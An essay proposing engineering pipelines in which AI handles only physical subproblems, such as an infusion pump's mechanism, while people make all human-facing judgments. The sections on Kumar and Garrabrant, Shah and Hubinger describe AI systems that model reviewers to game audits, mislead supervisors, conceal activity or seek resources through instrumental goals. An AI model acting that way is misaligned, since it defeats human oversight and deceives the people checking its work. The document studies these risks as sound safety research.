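# Dividing engineering design so that AI solves the physical problems and people make every human-facing judgment

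## The proposal and the reasons for it

A divided pipeline is an engineering design process in which an AI solves only physical subproblems and people make all the human-facing judgments. A physical subproblem is a design task whose answer engineers can check by calculation, simulation or measurement, such as finding how thick a bracket must be or how hot a motor will run. A human-facing judgment is a design decision whose right answer depends on what users, operators, regulators or the public will perceive, decide or do.

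To design an infusion pump, for example, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at the bedside, human engineers write a specification of the objective, constraints and test conditions. For the pumping mechanism, it might give a range of flow rates, the largest tolerable error, the viscosity of the fluids, a mass limit, a list of materials with their properties, and the height from which the casing must survive a fall. The AI receives only this specification, without nurses' complaints about earlier pumps or letters from the regulator. It returns a mechanism consisting of the geometry, the choice of motor, a predicted flow error and the simulation files behind the prediction. People decide everything that affects other people, from the key layout and alarm sound to the evidence for the regulator and the choice of the first hospitals. They also judge whether a nurse at the end of a night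 shift could enter ten times the dose. They give the AI a verdict on each candidate mechanism, which may be a pass or fail, a score or written comments.

The strict division between physical problems and human-facing judgments comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make powerful AI systems do what people want. Some alignment researchers suspect that a very capable AI would be safer if it had little information about people, and physical problems are the obvious work for such a system. Apart from this strictness, many engineers would see little difference between the proposal and the ordinary use of simulation software. Nobody appears to have published a trial of the complete arrangement, so the case for it rests on argument.

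### When a good-looking design is a good design

Much of that argument comes from *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant published in early 2019. Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. They had noticed that most practical plans for safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broadly human or greater ability) rely on a human model, which in the widest sense is any representation that predicts people. The plans they had in mind train a system on what people say, choose or approve of, so that it learns what people value.

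The proposal rests partly on a distinction between people's actual preferences, which are what they would want on reflection, and their procedures for evaluating things, such as saying yes or no to a description after a few minutes' thought. A human model captures the procedures. A system that optimises hard against a model of approval can therefore achieve high approval and a poor result. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value as a measure once someone optimises for it.

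In Kumar and Garrabrant's example, the developers of an AGI want it to design a new city's mass transit system, but they are not certain that the AGI is safe. They first run it in a sandbox, a closed test environment, on data for an invented city. Then they try more outlandish invented cities to see whether it copes with different kinds of input. Each time, it produces what looks like a reasonable transit plan, with metrics and arguments to support it. The developers must then decide whether to load the real city's data and build the result.

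For Kumar and Garrabrant, how far reviewers can trust a transit plan that looks good depends largely on whether the AGI models people. If it does not, the plan probably looks good because it is good, since the system had no other way to make it attractive. If it does, the plan may look good partly because of the transit engineering and partly because the system knows what reviewers like, and the reviewers cannot tell how much each contributed. They have to rely on human judgment because no instrument measures actual preferences, so any gap between the two leads to errors in only one direction, toward plans that please reviewers but do not work.

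The step is one of conditional probability, and Bayes' rule shows what it depends on:

P(good | looks good) = P(looks good | good) × P(good) ÷ [P(looks good | good) × P(good) + P(looks good | bad) × P(bad)]

Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all plans are good and that reviewers pass 90 per cent of the good plans and 10 per cent of the bad ones. A plan that passes then has a 90 per cent chance of being good. If the system models its reviewers well enough to get 80 per cent of its bad plans passed, that chance falls to about 53 per cent. A defender of human models can fairly reply that such a system would also produce more good plans, because it would better understand what riders want. On these figures, about 89 per cent of its plans would have to be good to bring the chance back to 90 per cent. Whether a human model brings that large a gain is an empirical question, and Kumar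 and Garrabrant offered no measurements.

They argue that human modelling puts independent audits at risk. An independent audit is a human check on a design that nothing has optimised to pass that check. Human modelling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the auditing process, meaning that each reveals more about the other. They compare this to a school test. A pupil's mark reflects knowledge of the subject if the pupil has studied the subject. If the pupil has studied past papers instead, the mark reflects skill at tests, and the higher it is, the less a teacher can learn from it about anything else.

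Leaving out the human model does not make the audit perfectly independent. If reviewers reject a plan and the developers rework the system until its plans pass, they are still selecting for plans that pass, though Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than optimisation by the AI itself. Physical subproblems have a further advantage, which is less obvious in the transit example: a bench test measures a pump's flow error regardless of how the drawing looks. The audit's independence matters most for anything the specification left out, because an inspector has to notice it unaided.

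### Bugs, manipulation and oversight

Kumar and Garrabrant also ask what happens if the theory behind a system is sound but its programmers make a mistake. They want every system close to the intended one, differing from it by some bug, to be safe as well. Faulty behaviour seems more dangerous to them when it depends on information about human preferences. Their toy example is a sign error in the system's objective. With the sign flipped, a system meant to solve puzzles fails at puzzles, while one meant to satisfy people has a detailed guide to what they most want to avoid.

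A good psychological model also makes it easier for a faulty system to break into supposedly secure computers, conceal its activity or mislead its supervisors, because the model predicts what people will overlook and how they will respond. Kumar and Garrabrant describe human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space". They add that outsiders could extort a system that cares about human values by threatening those values. Two other concerns are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be capable of suffering, and a system that predicts agents might come to contain unintended agents with aims of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant thought the added risk of such agents was small.

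By 2021 Garrabrant thought the essay had left out the best argument for its proposal. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is the edited transcript of a conversation in which he explained why to Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. His revised reason concerns oversight, which means looking inside a system to check that it is doing the intended work. He suggested that with twenty years of serious effort, researchers might learn to tell a model that is computing physics from one that is computing something about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether a model represents people in order to help them or to manipulate them. On this view, much reasoning about people is harmless, but the line should still be drawn between physics and people because an overseer has some chance of detecting when a system crosses it.

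This argument is better than the original but more demanding, because it requires tools that reveal what a model represents internally. A firm that withholds data about people but cannot inspect the AI gets the benefit described in the audit argument, but very little of the benefit described here.

### Training an AI on science alone

The closest thing to a technical plan is "STEM AI" (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics), one of the proposals that *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to verify that its computations stay within that domain. Evan Hubinger, then also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, credited Kumar and Garrabrant with the reasons for the plan. He judged every proposal by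 the same four tests.

| Test | What it asks | Hubinger's assessment of STEM AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | If a model really pursued the training objective, would people like that model? | Probably not, in the limit |
| Inner alignment | Will training produce a model that pursues this objective and no other? | Unclear; the sandbox condition alone is not enough |
| Training competitiveness | Could a team with a reasonable lead afford the training without losing its lead? | Depends on how well machine learning copes with STEM problems compared with language or robotics |
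| Performance competitiveness | Would the finished system do what people want advanced AI for? | Poor for general use, possibly excellent if the aim is new technology |

"In the limit" refers to the best possible performer on the training problems. Hubinger thought such a system would probably acquire convergent instrumental goals (aims that serve almost any other aim, such as getting more resources), and that these would bring it into conflict with people despite its ignorance of them. He hoped that inner alignment techniques would prevent this in practice, and that the absence of human models would make those techniques easier to apply.

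His more specific doubt about the sandbox is that a model that deals only with scientific problems might create other models while solving them, and nothing confines those models to science. He saw two possible remedies. Developers could try to prevent any optimisation process from arising inside the model, or they could ensure that every such process is myopic, meaning that it evaluates an output against a fixed standard without regard to the output's later consequences. An engineering firm faces a mild form of the problem whenever a design AI trains its own surrogate models (fast approximations to a slow simulation), because a review of the main system does not automatically cover them.

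Hubinger was less pessimistic about performance than the table suggests. He named protein folding and nanotechnology as purely scientific problems whose solution could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. His separate objection, which applied to none of the other ten proposals, was that STEM AI cannot do alignment research. Its safety comes from not modelling people, but aligning an AI with people requires modelling them. STEM AI could therefore produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without improving the understanding of how to make such AI safe. He was unsure whether concentrating on something like whole-brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer, would help. A pump maker can leave this objection to others, since it concerns STEM AI as a strategy for the world and has little bearing on the safety of a pump.

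### Whether an AI without human models can do enough

Kumar and Garrabrant did not claim that their arguments settled the matter, and they listed four difficulties. The most basic is working out how to use a machine that excels at proving theorems, or at atomically precise manufacturing, to make people's lives better. Someone has to turn useful tasks into well-specified tasks that make no reference to people, and Kumar and Garrabrant allow only humans, or systems that do not model humans, to do this. In a divided pipeline, the engineers do all of this specification themselves.

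That burden is heavy because explicit objectives usually omit something that people care about, which is why many researchers would rather have the machine infer the goal from people. Implicit human models are a subtler difficulty. A transit network exists to carry passengers, so any statement of the transit problem reveals something about passengers, and even an abstract puzzle reveals a little about whoever composed it. Avoiding human models may also limit performance, since copying aspects of human thought may turn out to be the best route to a capable system, and doing so may bring in information about human preferences that is hard to separate out. Kumar and Garrabrant concluded that developers should decide early whether human modelling is a good idea, and then either do it very well or not at all.

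Shah pressed hardest on performance. He granted that an AI can do superhuman scientific work without learning from people, and cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. But he would bet against training an AI to reason well about science in general the same way. Without human examples, he thought, developers would need something like an evolutionary process to discover good reasoning from scratch, and learning it from humans is so much easier that this approach will usually win. Garrabrant accepted part of this, acknowledging that a system that discovers its own way of reasoning may reason in an alien way that is hard to follow, which is a different danger from manipulation. He wanted researchers to study both dangers because he wasn't satisfied with any existing plan.

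Bensinger records that both men thought the approach unlikely to succeed, but they disagreed about the alternative. Shah had more confidence in methods such as iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model learns from human experts who are helped by AI assistants. He thought such methods were more than 100 times as likely to work. He mostly accepted that a science-only AI would be safer if it were somewhat smarter than people, but he thought this advantage was limited. A vastly more capable system with its own goals would have reason to seek resources, and therefore to learn about the outside world and the people in it, and it might learn very quickly.

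In a summary he posted beneath the transcript, Shah wrote that a plausible path to success with very little human modelling seemed much less likely to him, and that he wanted far more work on human oversight. But he thought it worth steering AI towards tasks that need little human modelling, such as physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing. He regarded that effort as roughly independent of technical research. Shah therefore supports steering AI towards such tasks, but not the strict boundary.

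How much the designer of a divided pipeline should worry about his pessimism depends on the AI. AlphaFold is a good precedent for a narrow system that solves one well-defined family of problems, and designing a pump mechanism may need no more than that. His bet counts against using a single AI for every physical subproblem, because the obvious candidates are general language models, which have already learned a great deal about people from human text.

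### Bodies, judgment and institutions

Engineers use the term "human model" for three largely unrelated things. A crash-test dummy predicts physical effects on the body, such as how far a chest compresses or which bone breaks. Other models predict individual judgments, such as whether passengers will call a seat comfortable or whether an inspector will like a drawing. A third kind predicts the decisions of institutions, such as whether a regulator will license a pump or a city council will pay for a tram line.

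Kumar and Garrabrant do not sort human models in this way, but their argument applies most strongly to models of individual judgment. An audit is an act of judgment, and manipulation works by anticipating judgment, so a model of what people notice, believe and approve of is dangerous on both counts. The argument also applies to models of institutions, because some institutions carry out audits. If an AI optimises a design against a forecast of the regulator's decision, the regulator's check is no longer independent, even if the forecast does not model any particular official's psychology.

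The argument mostly does not apply to models of human bodies. Kumar and Garrabrant define human models in terms of values, cognition and behaviour, and a table of bone strengths would not help an AI predict what an inspector will overlook. The table still carries some risk, since a system with a flipped sign in its objective could do more harm with it than without it. But a divided pipeline can probably give its AI a good deal of anatomy without weakening the audit much. Some specifications are harder to classify. One for an alarm may depend both on the quietest tone a human ear can detect, which is a fact about bodies, and on whether a nurse who hears the tone will leave another patient to answer it, which is a matter of judgment.

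### Speed, competition and leakage

Anyone setting up or evaluating a divided pipeline needs to know how much the division slows the work. An AI may return hundreds of mechanisms overnight, but the people who must judge them work office hours. If human review takes up most of the schedule, a faster AI will hardly shorten it.

Competition could also undermine this division of work, because a rival that lets its AI make the human-facing judgments too may sell sooner or more cheaply. A reader of the transcript, PoignardAzur, asked why AI companies would use any of these careful methods instead of whatever gives the best results fastest at the lowest price. Shah replied that he and Garrabrant knew of these incentives but hadn't discussed them because the two of them probably agreed on how strong the incentives are. He guessed that Garrabrant would say they are hard to overcome and that any plan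 will involve some hard step.

Information about people can also leak into the AI or its designs through data, specifications or verdicts. Shah initially believed that how much an AI learns about people depends far more on the task than on the source of the feedback. Garrabrant pointed out that in methods such as amplification, people also oversee how the system reaches its answers. They concluded that feedback can be almost free of information about people if it covers only results, but probably not if it covers the process. Shah accepted the point for physics, where he guessed that process feedback multiplies the information about people tenfold, though he said he had made the number up. For sales or marketing, he guessed an increase of about 1 per cent. If he is even roughly right, the engineers of the infusion pump should be wary of their own written comments, because a flow-rate problem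 contains so little about people that the AI may learn about them mainly from its reviewers.

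## Sorting design tasks into physical and human-facing

To set up a divided pipeline, a team starts by listing the design tasks and deciding who takes each one. Most tasks involve both physical problems and human-facing judgments. "Design the alarm", for instance, includes choosing a speaker and a tone, setting a rule for when the tone sounds, and guessing what a busy nurse will do on hearing it. Engineers have no standard test for separating these parts. The procedure proposed here is new, and nobody has tried it on a real project.

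### Three questions for each task

Before sorting the tasks, the engineers split each one into questions that each have one kind of answer. "Design the alarm" becomes "How loud must the alarm be one metre from the pump?", "What rise in pressure should set it off?" and "Should it sound again if the nurse restarts the pump?" They then ask three things about each question.

1. Would the right answer change if the users or the regulator were different?
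2. Can a calculation, simulation or measurement check the answer, without anyone's opinion?
3. Does changing the answer force people to reopen a human-facing decision?

To test whether a task depends on users or regulators, the engineers imagine replacing hospital nurses with patients at home, or one country's regulator with another's. If the right answer to the task would change, the task depends on people. Many such tasks become physical once a person has expressed the need as a number, so the engineers fix the number and repeat the test. If the answer no longer changes, the AI can do the task, and a person still chooses the number.

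Asking how a design will be checked shows that some tasks are human-facing even when everyone agrees on the aim. All hospitals want a screen on which no one enters ten times the intended dose, but no instrument measures whether a screen prevents that error, so someone has to watch nurses use it.

The question about reopening decisions concerns side effects. For example, a new gear train may meet every number in the specification and still hum at the same pitch as the alarm. The answer should list the decisions that people would have to revisit. If the list is empty, the AI can revise its design freely. If it is long, the AI can still take the task, but the specification should limit what people will experience in the finished product, such as noise, mass or the force that closes a door, and a person should review any design that exceeds those limits.

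This list is almost never empty for a pump already on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears infusion pumps for sale, said in its final 2014 guidance that it expected most modifications to need a new 510(k). In this submission, the manufacturer shows that a new or modified device is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. Before the first submission, the same modification may take only another night of simulation, so the engineers should ask the question again once they have submitted the design.

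When it is unclear whether a task is physical or human-facing, people should do it. Keeping a physical task by mistake takes the engineers some extra hours, but handing over a human-facing one gives the AI a reason to model people, which the division is meant to prevent.

### Twelve tasks from an infusion pump

The table applies the questions to the hospital infusion pump. "Number first" means a task becomes physical only after a person has turned a need into a number.

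| Task | Different answer for different users or regulators? | Can a measurement check it? | What a change may reopen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump mechanism | No, given the flow range, error limit and fluids | Yes, on a bench | Tubing instructions, if the tube's path moves | Physical |
| Battery heat | No, given the load and room temperature | Yes, with a probe | Usually nothing | Physical |
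| Drug loss into the tubing material | No, for a given drug | Yes, by chemical analysis | The list of drugs on the label | Physical |
| Flow accuracy | Yes, a pump for newborns may need a tighter limit | Yes, given a limit | Labelling | Number first |
| Battery running time | Yes, it depends on how long patients are away from a socket | Yes, given the hours | Low-battery warning, training | Number first |
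| Casing and door strength | Yes, it depends on how staff load, clean and drop the pump | Yes, given the loads | Cleaning instructions | Number first |
| Alarm loudness | Yes, it depends on the ward and the listener | Partly | Volume settings, training | Number first, then a trial with users |
| Rule for repeating the blockage alarm | Yes | No | Screen messages, training | Human-facing |
| Dose-entry screen | Yes | No | Labelling, training | Human-facing |
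| Labelling and instructions | Yes | No | Training, regulatory file | Human-facing |
| Regulatory file | Yes | No | Possibly any decision the regulator questions | Human-facing |
| Ward training | Yes | No | Instructions, if staff misread them | Human-facing |

The three physical tasks still depend on people, but only through numbers that people set in other tasks. For example, the mechanism has to meet an error limit, which someone chooses as part of the flow accuracy task.

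Specifying and testing a pump's flow accuracy involves both human-facing and physical tasks. FDA asks manufacturers to argue that their accuracy specification suits the pump's intended use, including the therapeutic range of the fluids, which takes clinical judgment. It also asks them to show that the flow stays accurate when temperature, pressure and viscosity change, which takes bench tests that an AI can anticipate in simulation. FDA tells manufacturers to consider the period over which they define accuracy. Clinicians have to supply that period as well as a percentage, because a pump can deliver the right volume over a day while running fast for ten minutes and slow for the next ten.

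The strength a pump's casing needs depends partly on how staff use the pump. FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems* describes a door hinge with a hairline crack. Someone had fitted the tubing slightly out of line, which put stress on the door each time it closed. An engineer who calculated the hinge stress from the drawings would have assumed a correctly fitted tube and found nothing wrong. The calculation is physical, but the load comes from how staff fit the tubing, so a person has to observe them and add the load to the specification. Cleaning raises the same difficulty, since staff may damage a pump with a method they believe is acceptable.

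Alarm loudness is only partly a physical problem. A sound-level meter can confirm the decibels at one metre, but it cannot show whether anyone will respond. Background noise can drown out an alarm, and people who hear frequent false alarms learn to ignore real ones. The FDA describes a patient who returns from a walk and forgets to plug in the pump. The low-battery alarm sounds, but somebody has set the speaker volume too low to be heard, and the pump shuts down even though the battery and speaker may both have met their specifications.

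A recall by the manufacturer Baxter Healthcare suggests that the rule for repeating an infusion pump's blockage alarm is not a purely physical task, although an engineer might well treat this small piece of control logic as one. After a user acknowledged an alarm for a blockage upstream of the pump, Baxter's pump changed how it detected blockages. If the user then restarted the infusion without fully clearing the line, the alarm might not sound again. Over five years, Baxter received 51 reports of serious injuries and three of deaths potentially associated with this fault, according to IVTeam's *Baxter infusion pump recall reported by FDA* (2022). Whether the change is safe depends on how often people restart a pump with the line still partly blocked, which bench tests cannot measure.

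Preparing the regulatory file involves both physical and human-facing tasks. FDA recommends that manufacturers submit a safety assurance case, a structured argument consisting of claims about the pump, supporting evidence, and reasoning that connects the two. An AI's simulation results can serve as evidence. People should write the claims and the reasoning, because these are meant to satisfy a reviewer, whose check has to stay independent of the AI.

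### Where infusion pumps fail

FDA's records give a rough idea of how much a good mechanism leaves unsolved. From 2005 to 2009 the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with infusion pumps, according to FDA's *White Paper* (2010). Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in the same period. FDA put 14 of them in Class I, for a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, and 70 in Class II, for harm that is temporary, reversible or unlikely to be serious. About 1 per cent of the reports concerned deaths, 34 per cent serious injuries and 62 per cent malfunctions, according to FDA's *Letter to Infusion Pump Manufacturers* (2010).

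These figures classify the reports by outcome, not by whether the failure was in use or in the mechanism, so they can't show what share of the harm a mechanism designer could not have prevented. FDA named software defects, user interface issues, and mechanical or electrical failures as the most common types of problem. When it announced its final guidance, FDA (2014) again listed human factors, a category that includes more than use error, among the most frequently reported problems. Failures in use were therefore common, but the available records don't show what percentage of the problems they made up.

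A precise split would be hard to make even with every report available, because the same symptom can have causes on both sides. If a nurse means to enter 10 millilitres an hour and the pump delivers 100, a key may have stuck, the electronics may have registered one press as two, or the nurse may have pressed twice. FDA lists the stuck key as a mechanical hazard, the failed protection against double registration as a hardware hazard, and the double press as a use hazard. The agency's white paper, however, describes the electronic fault as a software defect.

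More recent counts have the same limitation. FDA's yearly totals for patient-controlled analgesia pumps, with which patients give themselves pain relief, add up to 22,831 reports from 2021 into 2026. Breakage appears in 5,301 of them, corrosion in 3,528 and cracks in 3,330, ahead of problems with markings or labelling in 2,972 and with the alarm system in 1,506. The codes describe the state of the device and not how it got there, so a door that cracked because someone misaligned the tubing counts as a crack. The high counts for breakage, corrosion and cracks therefore don't establish that most of these problems are work for a materials engineer.

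Use hazards also differ in kind from the others. FDA observes that they "can exist even when a pump operates in accordance with its specifications", since they arise from the interaction with a human operator. An AI could therefore meet the specification it was given and leave every use hazard in place. The manufacturer also cannot treat all of these hazards as training problems for hospitals to solve. FDA accepted that some events may result from user error, but attributed many to deficiencies in design and engineering, which can cause problems directly or lead users to make mistakes. One of its examples is a screen that does not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms.

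People, then, must do some of their work before the AI receives its specification. FDA's guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) includes the patient, the user and the environment in the "infusion pump system", along with the pump. Engineers who draw up their task list from the parts list alone will miss those three.

### Earlier ways of dividing the work

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have sorted tasks between people and machines since 1951, an activity they call function allocation. That year, the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the design of a future air traffic control system, which included a list of 11 statements about what people and machines each do better. De Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint the list in full in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. People appeared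 to surpass the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines appeared better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

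Taken literally, the list implies that engineers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. But Fitts and his co-authors warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would later build, and recognised that cost, training and the maintenance of skills might also matter. The engineer Thomas Sheridan now considers the list well out of date. His *Automation as alien* points out that sensors and computers have overtaken people on many of its items. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory that explains the allocations engineers tend to make, not as a method for making them.

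A divided pipeline uses a different criterion from Fitts's rule. Under Fitts's rule, the dose-entry screen would pass to the AI once it designed better screens than people do. Under the three questions, the screen stays with people however good the AI becomes, because the right answer still depends on how nurses read the screen and press its buttons. This sorting is more stable than Fitts's, but the firm deliberately gives up whatever the AI could have added to the human-facing work.

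Fitts's list also treats each task as a single block. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. On the accompanying ten-level scale, a person does everything at level 1, and the computer offers a full set of alternatives at level 2. To choose a level, designers first consider the consequences for the human operator, including mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill.

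The scheme concerns operators running a system, but it also applies to design work, where it reveals a gap that a simple list of tasks would hide. For the pump mechanism, people gather the measurements and write the specification, the AI analyses thousands of geometries almost automatically, people select one of its candidates, and a workshop builds it. For the dose-entry screen, people should perform all four functions. A firm could claim that "people design the screen" while an AI reads ten years of nurses' complaints and summarises them for the designers. People would still make the decision, but the AI would have gathered and analysed information about users, and would have received a good deal of it in the process. Anyone judging a claimed division should therefore ask who performs each of the four functions in every human-facing task.

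Researchers dispute how well such schemes predict what happens in practice. In a reply to a colleague, Jamieson and Skraaning took up his suggestion that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. They welcomed a wider set of ideas, including teamwork and trust. That doubt matters less for identifying who performed a function than for predicting how well people will perform it.

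### Dekker and Woods's objection

The most serious challenge to any sorting procedure comes from *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (Dekker and Woods, 2002). "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at" and is the usual nickname for lists like Fitts's. Dekker and Woods argue that such methods assume substitution, the idea that a machine can take over a person's task and leave everything else unchanged. In their view, the most important effect of automation is that it changes the nature of people's work, so workers need new skills and habits. They want designers to ask how people and machines can work together instead of who does what.

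In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) had already discussed how automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than eliminate them, for instance when the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions. The worry persists in *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024), which cites Dekker and Woods in support of moving beyond "who does what" towards an approach that gives weight to ethics and cooperation.

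One part of the objection does not apply to the three questions. Dekker and Woods, in a passage that de Winter and Dodou quote, reject the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses". The questions do not assume fixed strengths, because they do not compare abilities.

The part about changed work does apply. A mechanical engineer who designs a pump without AI opens and closes the prototype's door many times a day, and notices if it takes two hands. No task list includes this check, because it happens in the course of the design work. Once the AI designs the mechanism, nobody is in a position to notice, and the problem may go undiscovered until the first trial with nurses. The three questions don't reveal this loss because they are applied only to tasks that someone has written down.

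The division also creates new tasks. Somebody must write the specification, check the assumptions in the AI's simulations, choose among dozens of mechanisms that all pass, and explain to the regulator a design that no person produced. The engineers should add these tasks to the list and sort again. Nearly all of them will stay with people, so handing the mechanism to the AI takes one job from the engineers and gives them several smaller ones. The engineers should also keep some contact with the hardware, such as by building and handling every shortlisted mechanism. That would restore part of what the old job provided, but engineers who only review designs would still slowly lose the ability to produce them.

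Dekker and Woods would probably not be satisfied with a longer list. They recommend making automated systems effective team players that coordinate their work with people, which conflicts with the purpose of a divided pipeline. Such coordination requires a model of individual people's judgment, because the system has to predict what its colleagues know and what they will overlook, and decide when to interrupt them. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep that model out of the AI. A firm that wants the safety benefit has to accept an AI that coordinates badly and have its engineers do the coordinating.

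### Drawing the dependencies

The question about reopened decisions produces a list for each task, and a design structure matrix combines those lists in one table. The same tasks run down the side and across the top. A mark means that the task in its row needs information from the task in its column. If the tasks are listed in the order the engineers plan to do them, a mark to the left of the diagonal means that a task needs information from an earlier one, and a mark to the right means that an earlier task may need revision after a later one is done.

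The example below covers eight tasks for the pump. The marks are illustrative, and a real team would fill them in by asking the person responsible for each task what they need to know.

| Task | Who | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flow accuracy limit | People | – | X | | | | | | |
| 2. Pump mechanism | AI | X | – | | X | | | | |
| 3. Battery | AI | | X | – | | X | | | |
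| 4. Alarms | People | | X | X | – | | | | |
| 5. Dose-entry screen | People | X | | | X | – | | | |
| 6. Labelling | People | X | X | X | X | X | – | | |
| 7. Regulatory file | People | X | X | X | X | X | X | – | |
| 8. Ward training | People | | X | | X | X | X | | – |

The mechanism's design depends on the accuracy limit and on whether the alarm designers need a pressure sensor in the tube path. The choice of battery depends on how much power the motor uses and how bright the screen must be. The alarm designers need to know how much noise the motor makes and how much warning a failing battery gives. Labelling depends on almost everything else. FDA, for example, recommends that it include the accuracy specifications, the alarm limits and a complete representation of the user interface.

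Of the 24 marks, 11 connect a task done by people with one done by the AI. The first five tasks also form a closed loop. The accuracy limit depends on what the mechanism can achieve, the mechanism on the alarms, the alarms on the battery, the battery on the screen, and the screen on the accuracy limit, which determines how fine a dose step the screen should offer. Both of the AI's tasks are in this loop, so the AI cannot finish the physical design before the people start on the rest, even though each of its tasks looks separable on its own.

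People can cut some of these connections by fixing a number early. If they set a power budget for the screen, work on the battery no longer has to wait for the screen design. If they decide at the start that the tube path will hold a pressure sensor of a certain size, work on the mechanism no longer has to wait for the alarm design. However, the screen's designers may later want more brightness than the budget allows, and must then either do without it or reopen the battery design.

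After those two cuts, one loop remains, between the accuracy limit and the mechanism. Suppose the AI finds no mechanism under the mass limit that keeps the error below 2 per cent. Someone must then decide whether patients can safely tolerate 3 per cent or whether nurses will put up with a heavier pump. The team can use the same matrix to calculate how much rework such loops cause, but reordering the tasks cannot remove this one.

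## Writing a physical specification from human requirements

Four of the twelve pump tasks become physical problems only after a person has turned a need into a number. The battery task is the simplest. Patients need the pump to keep running while they are away from a wall socket, but an optimiser cannot use that requirement as stated. The engineers have to choose a quantity (hours of running time), a limit, and the test conditions.

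In an invented example, observers time 200 trips that patients make away from a socket and find that 190 end within four hours. The engineers write "at least 4 hours at 25 millilitres an hour and 20 °C, on a battery that has been through 300 charges". The AI can now work on the battery without any information about patients. But by choosing four hours, someone has accepted that the pump could run down on one trip in twenty. The figure is also based only on the wards that the observers visited, and it may not hold if patients change their habits. Patients who learn that the new pump lasts longer may stay away from a socket for longer.

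### The Head Injury Criterion

Car makers have designed to a number of this kind for decades. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection*, the US government sets out to reduce deaths and the severity of injuries by limiting the forces and accelerations that dummies undergo in test crashes. For the head, the limit applies to the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), a score that engineers calculate from the acceleration of the dummy's head:

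HIC = the maximum, over all t₁ and t₂, of (t₂ − t₁) × [ (1 ÷ (t₂ − t₁)) × ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5

The integral runs from t₁ to t₂, both in seconds, and a(t) is the size of the head's linear acceleration in multiples of gravity (g). For every stretch of the crash up to 15 milliseconds long, engineers average the acceleration, raise the average to the power 2.5 and multiply by the length of the stretch. The highest result is the score, which must not exceed 700 for an adult dummy. A steady acceleration of just under 74 g for 15 milliseconds gives 700. Doubling the acceleration multiplies the score by about 5.7, while doubling the duration of a shorter blow only doubles it.

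An optimiser can calculate this score for thousands of simulated crashes without consulting anyone. The human evidence behind the score was collected much earlier. Eppinger, Sun and colleagues trace its history in *Development of Improved Injury Criteria* (1999), written for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In the 1950s, Gurdjian and co-workers struck cadaver heads and used skull fracture as a sign of brain injury. In 1960, Lissner and co-workers related the front-to-back acceleration of the head to how long it lasted, which produced the Wayne State Tolerance Curve. Gadd turned the curve into an index, and in 1971 Versace proposed a version of the present formula.

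Every source of data behind such criteria has a weakness. Researchers can test volunteers only at levels too low to injure them, and most volunteers are military personnel. Cadaver tissue has begun to degrade, and cadavers have no blood pressure or muscle tension. Animals have both, but researchers must convert their anatomy and injuries to human scale. Eppinger and colleagues accept that researchers cannot afford enough tests for a statistically adequate sample, so they have to pool the data they have and apply judgement.

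The inference from skull fracture to brain injury looks particularly weak. Eppinger and colleagues say that 80 per cent of concussion cases also had a linear skull fracture. Mueller, MacAlister and colleagues, in *Comparison of HIC and BrIC Head Injury Risk*, say the reverse, that a large proportion of people with fractures also have concussion. Both attribute their claim to work that Melvin published in 1993. If the first claim is right, a limit that prevented every fracture could still miss the 20 per cent of concussions that occur without one. We can't work out from the second how many concussions occur without a fracture. An engineer who wanted to know what the limit protects against would have to go back to the original data.

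NHTSA's choice of time window for HIC was partly a policy decision, reflecting how many cars it expected to fail as well as what it knew about head injuries. In 1986 the agency considered calculating HIC over at most 17 milliseconds, which would have cut the failure rate in the available crash tests from 46 to 35 per cent. Tests on volunteers suggested that longer, gentler accelerations rarely injure anyone, but the agency did not want to change the pass rate much, so it chose 36 milliseconds and kept the limit at 1,000. In 1999 it proposed the 15-millisecond window with the lower limit of 700.

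NHTSA scaled the adult male limit by size and tissue strength to get limits for other body sizes. The scale factor for HIC is the strength ratio to the power 2.5, divided by the length ratio to the power 1.5. With equal tissue strength, a head nine-tenths as long would therefore have a limit 17 per cent higher. But in its final rule NHTSA kept the limit at 700 for the small female dummy, because the original experiments covered adult heads of that size. It also chose 700 for the six-year-old dummy, because no data justified a higher tolerance for young children than for adults. Eppinger and colleagues proposed 570 for a three-year-old and 390 for a one-year-old.

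### What a low score can hide

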